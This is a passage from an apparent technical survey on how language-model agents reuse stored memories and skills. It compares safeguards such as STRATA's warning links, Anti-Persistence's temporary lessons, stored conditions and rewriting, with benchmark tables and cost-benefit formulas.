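Zhu and colleagues designed STRATA, a memory system, for procedures that look alike but lead in opposite directions. Their motivation was a failure by Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory, which scored −100 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on "find-living", a family of ScienceWorld tasks that an agent without memory solved. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Hermes scored −80. According to Zhu and colleagues, Hermes copied, step by step, a procedure for the opposite goal and ended in a state that the benchmark penalises. Over all 23 ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 with the weaker model and 55.8 with the stronger one, compared with 75.7 and 80.6 for the agent without memory.

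STRATA gives each stored procedure tags for its operation and object, such as "heat" and "tin". It then scores the match between a new task and the procedure:

score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × purpose + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × words

- Content is the cosine similarity between the new task and a description of what the procedure does.
- Purpose is the cosine similarity between the new task and the procedure's stated goal and conditions of use.
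- Tags is the number of tags the two have in common, divided by the number of different tags they have between them.
- Words is the overlap in their wording.

Suppose the new task is "heat the tin" and the memory contains a procedure for "cool the tin". Plausible values might be 0.9 for content and 0.8 for purpose. The two share one of three tags (heat, cool and tin) and two of four words. The score is 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025, or about 0.69. With identical tags and everything else unchanged, it would be about 0.89. The different operation lowers the score by 0.20 but leaves it at almost twice the 0.35 that STRATA requires.

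The lower score helps if the memory also contains a procedure for heating tin, which would rank first. But the tag term treats operations and objects alike. A procedure for "heat the lead" also shares one of three tags with the new task. If its content and purpose values were both 0.7, it would score 0.58 and rank below the procedure for cooling tin.

STRATA therefore also links procedures whose operations are opposites. It finds them with a fixed list of two pairs, heat and cool, and create and delete. The objects can differ, since a procedure for melting lead could mislead an agent that has to freeze tin. When STRATA retrieves a procedure, it adds any linked opposites to the prompt with a warning not to confuse them. Zhu and colleagues tested the links with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

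| Warning links | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| Placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| Placed by rule from the list | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

WebArena's tasks take place on simulated websites, where opposite operations are rare, so the small gain there fits the explanation. The 18-point gain on ScienceWorld could come from just two of the 23 tasks changing from −100 to 100, so it is less certain than it looks. At the end of a run, STRATA's ScienceWorld memory contained only four task procedures. MemGen, a rival system without such links, averaged 92.8, which could differ from STRATA's 96.7 by chance. The 9-point gain on ALFWorld is more certain because it amounts to about 12 of 134 tasks.

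The main weakness is the short list. Neither pair obviously covers "find-living", so the results do not show that the links would have prevented the −100. The list also has no entry for left and right, or for a refund period that has changed from 30 days to 14. A link needs two stored procedures, so an agent that has only heated things would get no warning on its first cooling task. A warning also helps only if the language model acts on it.

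STRATA took 58.7 seconds per task, compared with 52.4 without memory, and nearly doubled the model's input text. Warnings might also make an agent too cautious. On ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, STRATA scored 93.6, below every other memory system. It is unclear whether warnings caused the low score, because the paper's main text implies that these tasks had no warning links, but according to the appendix they did.

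### Lessons that return after deletion

Many agents store general lessons as well as records of what they did. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong lesson could outlast its own deletion, a cycle they call error reproduction. In the corridors, it might work like this:

1. After ten corridors, the agent stores the lesson "exits are on the left".
2. In later corridors, it goes left first. If the exit is on the right, it turns round and still gets out.
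3. Its memory fills with successful attempts that begin with a step to the left.
4. The operator deletes the lesson but keeps the records.
5. The agent summarises its successes and concludes again that it should go left.

Digital signatures, a defence against planted memories, would not help here because the agent wrote both the lesson and the records itself.

The researchers' remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records and outcomes but discards every lesson after one use. For each task, the agent does the following:

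1. It finds up to ten similar past tasks and checks how well four ways of using old records worked on them. It can read the records directly, or have a language model turn them into action patterns, an overall strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid.
2. It usually chooses the way with the highest average reward, after adding a bonus for ways it has seldom tried. A success earns 1, minus 0.05 if the language model had to write guidance.
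3. It retrieves about five suitable records and, unless it is using them directly, writes guidance for this task.
4. It attempts the task, stores the new record and outcome, and deletes the guidance.

The bonus in the second step is 0.5 × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of similar tasks found and n is the number of those tasks on which the agent tried that approach. With ten similar tasks, an approach tried twice with an average reward of 0.4 scores 0.94, slightly more than the 0.91 for one tried six times with an average of 0.6.

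Wang and colleagues tested three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The success rates below are averages over the three benchmarks:

| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Records | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Records and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Records, with temporary lessons | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

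Every kind of memory did better than no memory on these averages, despite the paper's title. Adding stored lessons to the records improved Gemma but made the other two models worse. Anti-Persistence had the best average with all three models, but its lead with Gemma was small enough to be due to chance.

Another comparison varied only whether the agent discarded guidance after using it or stored it for later tasks. On ALFWorld, storing it reduced Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% and Qwen's from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models also did worse with storage on WebShop.

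These losses do not prove that faulty lessons lead to new faulty lessons, because an agent could do equally badly by reusing the same ones. The researchers also traced which lessons an agent had seen when it produced the records that a new lesson was based on. If the earlier lessons were associated with poor results, the new one was usually more likely to be as well, by as much as 55 percentage points in one setting. Hard tasks could explain the poor results in both cases, and the paper does not give the number of lessons in each group.

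Some feedback also remains under Anti-Persistence. If the agent goes left because of temporary guidance, the record will show it going left, and a later summary can contain the same advice. The method also doesn't prevent the agent from reusing a correct record of a task that only looks similar. Even when the method writes no guidance, it passes on the old records, so the agent rarely starts afresh once its memory has relevant entries.

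Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for an agent that kept only records. Call counts are a flawed measure of computation because they ignore the length of each call and make an agent that fails early look efficient. The method also gives up reliable lessons. Approving lessons before storing them doesn't guarantee that they will help. In a small test on WebShop, adding lessons approved by GPT-5.5 lowered Anti-Persistence's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, although the same kind of screening raised the score from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored lessons.

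### Comparing safeguards by mechanism

All the safeguards below act during use. Designers can also set thresholds, write conditions and test conversion rules before release.

| Safeguard | False analogies it catches | False analogies it misses | Useful reuse it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning links | Opposites on its list | Any other reversal | Little, unless warnings make the agent too cautious |
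| Temporary lessons | Overgeneral rules from earlier tasks | Correct records of look-alike tasks | Reliable lessons |
| Similarity threshold | Weak matches | Close look-alikes | Good matches that look different |
| Stored conditions | Differences that someone recorded and the agent can check | Unrecorded or hidden differences | Skills with conditions that are too strict |
| Trust that varies by state | Changes in what actions do | Changes in the goal | Good policies with inaccurate models |
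| Rewriting before use | Outdated commands and irrelevant details | Wrong plans that still seem to fit | Details that the rewrite drops |

### Abstaining when the match is weak

STRATA supplies memory only if at least one procedure scores 0.35 or higher. This removes weak matches with little overhead but does little to exclude close look-alikes. In the tin example, a threshold of 0.7 would exclude the procedure for cooling tin, but it would also exclude the useful one for heating lead.

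Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, makes abstention depend on more than similarity. The system answers questions about long conversations and documents. It first finds an answer without using past lessons, then lets a lesson change that answer only if it passes four checks:

- The lesson suits the kind of material, such as a conversation or a story.
- It keeps the kind of answer that the question asks for. For example, it does not shorten a full date to a year.
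- It stays within the evidence that the search found.
- Lessons of the same type have improved answers on other questions.

If any check fails, the agent keeps its first answer. For example, a lesson about counting events might help with "How many times did she visit?" but not with "How long did she stay?" Li reports consistent gains over reuse based on relevance alone.

The last check uses average results, so a lesson that misleads on a particular question can still pass if lessons of its type usually help. The method is also harder to apply to agents that take actions. An agent would first have to attempt the task without memory to have a fallback result. This is slow for long tasks and impossible if the first attempt deletes files the task needs.

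### Checking the conditions for reuse

An agent can also store the conditions under which a procedure works and check them before using it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, defines these conditions in terms of both what the agent observes and its current goal. For example, the agent can tell from its goal whether the task is heating or cooling, and from what it observes whether files have a backup. *SkillOps* (2026) also stores known ways each skill can fail and, where possible, a check on its result. Most memory systems have neither safeguard and, as Li and colleagues note, generally pass on past experience without testing whether its commands and assumptions still hold.

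*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines stored conditions with a language model that judges whether each retrieved skill applies. The model can answer yes, no or uncertain, and Skill-V removes a skill only after a confident no, which protects useful skills but lets doubtful ones through. Skill-V also revises a skill's criteria, which may be too loose if an attempt meets them but fails, or too strict if an attempt breaks them but succeeds. It accepts a revision only if the new criteria predict the results of stored attempts at least as well as the old ones.

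Skill-V completed 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of WebShop tasks, and Ma and colleagues report that its filter reduced incorrect use of skills. The overall scores are weak evidence of the filter's value, since Skill1, which has no such check, scored about 2 points higher on ALFWorld and 3 points lower on WebShop. Pu and colleagues' look-alike tests give more direct evidence for stored conditions, because removing the conditions nearly tripled the rate of harmful use.

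Skill-V chooses its skills once, at the start of a task, so it can miss a condition that changes later. Other designs check as they go:

- AgentRR, from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, replays recorded actions and uses small programs to check the present state and the values of each command. A clean-up script could check for a backup immediately before deleting anything.
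- *Skill-Pro* (2026) gives each skill written conditions for starting and stopping, and tests them against the current state.
- *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) has the agent reconsider which skill it needs before its next action, and again if an attempt fails or new evidence makes the match doubtful.

Repeated checks take more time, and an agent can't check a condition that nobody recorded or that it can't observe. In the eleventh corridor, the condition "the exit is on the left" prevents a mistake only if the agent can see the exit or a sign before it moves. If it can't, a cautious system would also reject the old policy in the first ten corridors.

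### Trusting an old policy only in some states

An old policy may be right in one part of a task and wrong in another. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts*, let an agent learn how much to trust each old policy in each state. The agent has a model of every old task that predicts what follows an action. After each step, it favours the old tasks whose models gave a high probability to what happened:

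new trust = old trust × predicted probability / total of these products over all old tasks

Suppose the agent trusts two old tasks equally in some state. It takes an action whose result had a probability of 0.8 under one task's model and 0.2 under the other's. The formula then sets the agent's trust in the two tasks to 0.8 and 0.2. A neural network shifts its outputs towards these values and generalises them to similar states.

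The researchers tested the idea in a four-room maze where each old task matched only one room. The agent learned which old policy to trust in each room. Agents guided by a single old policy throughout had not settled on a solution after 200,000 steps. The best version of the method turned this trust into a potential-based reward, which does not change the optimal policy.

The method assumes that the old and new tasks have the same subgoals and differ in what actions do. It could therefore detect reversed controls, because an old model would predict movement in the wrong direction. But it would miss the eleventh corridor, because a step left moves the agent left in every corridor. The old model's predictions would stay accurate while the agent walked away from the exit. The trust values also add up to 1, so if an agent has only one old policy, that policy always gets a trust value of 1. Gimelfarb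 and colleagues suggest adding a model of the new task to the mixture to reduce negative transfer, but did not test this.

Not all more recent reinforcement learners vary their trust in old policies by state. AMSC, for example, applies the same blend of old policies throughout a task. In language agents, Skill-Pro's start and stop conditions are a rough equivalent of trust that varies by state. People can read these conditions, so they are easier to correct than trust values inside a network.

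### Rewriting experience for the new task

A language model can rewrite old experience to suit a new task before the agent sees it. In ReMe, the memory system from Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, each stored lesson includes a description of when to use it. The system retrieves the five best matches, reorders them by relevance and rewrites them as one piece of guidance. The researchers tested these steps with Qwen3-8B on BFCL-V3, where agents complete tasks by calling software functions:

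| Memory | Average success | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 28.5% |
| Retrieved lessons | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| Reordered | 28.9% | 36.7% |
| Rewritten | 28.7% | 37.3% |
| Reordered and rewritten | 29.0% | 40.7% |

Rewriting the lessons added 1.5 points to the average on its own, but only 0.1 once ReMe had reordered them. It helped more with finding at least one solution in four attempts. In a separate comparison on 150 tasks, the agent with the whole system solved 17 tasks that it failed without memory, and failed 2 that it solved without memory (McNemar test, p ≈ 0.0007). But these were ordinary tasks, so the result does not show how ReMe would handle tasks that only look similar to past ones. On AppWorld, it added 2.5 seconds to an average of 21.4 seconds per task.

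Rewriting works best when the old plan is sound and only its details are out of date. The clearest example is MATE's fixed rules for converting commands, which cost less to run than a language model and are more predictable. Agents can also replace a detail with a parameter, as two did with the direction in the mirrored game. If the whole plan is wrong, rewriting could make matters worse because the plan would then look as if it were written for the new task.

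General insights helped Kim and colleagues' coding agents more than detailed records did, but general advice is not always safer. *MemTransfer* (2026) compared six forms of memory in a warehouse and found that summaries worked better than other forms when the starting point was new. When the routes were out of date, however, summaries lost more of their usual success than detailed records did.

### When a check is worth its cost

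A check should catch more harm than it causes by rejecting good matches. As before, q is the share of false matches, g the gain from good reuse and l the loss from bad reuse. If a check rejects a share c of false matches and a share w of good ones, and costs k per task, it improves on unchecked reuse when

qcl > (1 − q)wg + k

The MemHarness tests provide figures for c and w. In the simulated shop, the agent rejected unsuitable records only slightly more often than suitable ones. If good reuse helps as much as bad reuse harms, and the check adds no overhead, the check helps only when more than 48% of matches are false. At that point, the agent would do almost as well with no memory. In the household game, the agent rejected unsuitable records about ten times as often as suitable ones, so under the same assumptions the check helps once about 9% of matches are false. These figures exclude records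 that the agent adapted.

Strict checks are easier to justify when a mistake would do serious harm. For the file-deleting script, even the indiscriminate check from the shop is worthwhile if more than about 1 match in 330 is false. An agent can therefore use light, selective checks for routine work and save strict ones for actions it cannot undo.
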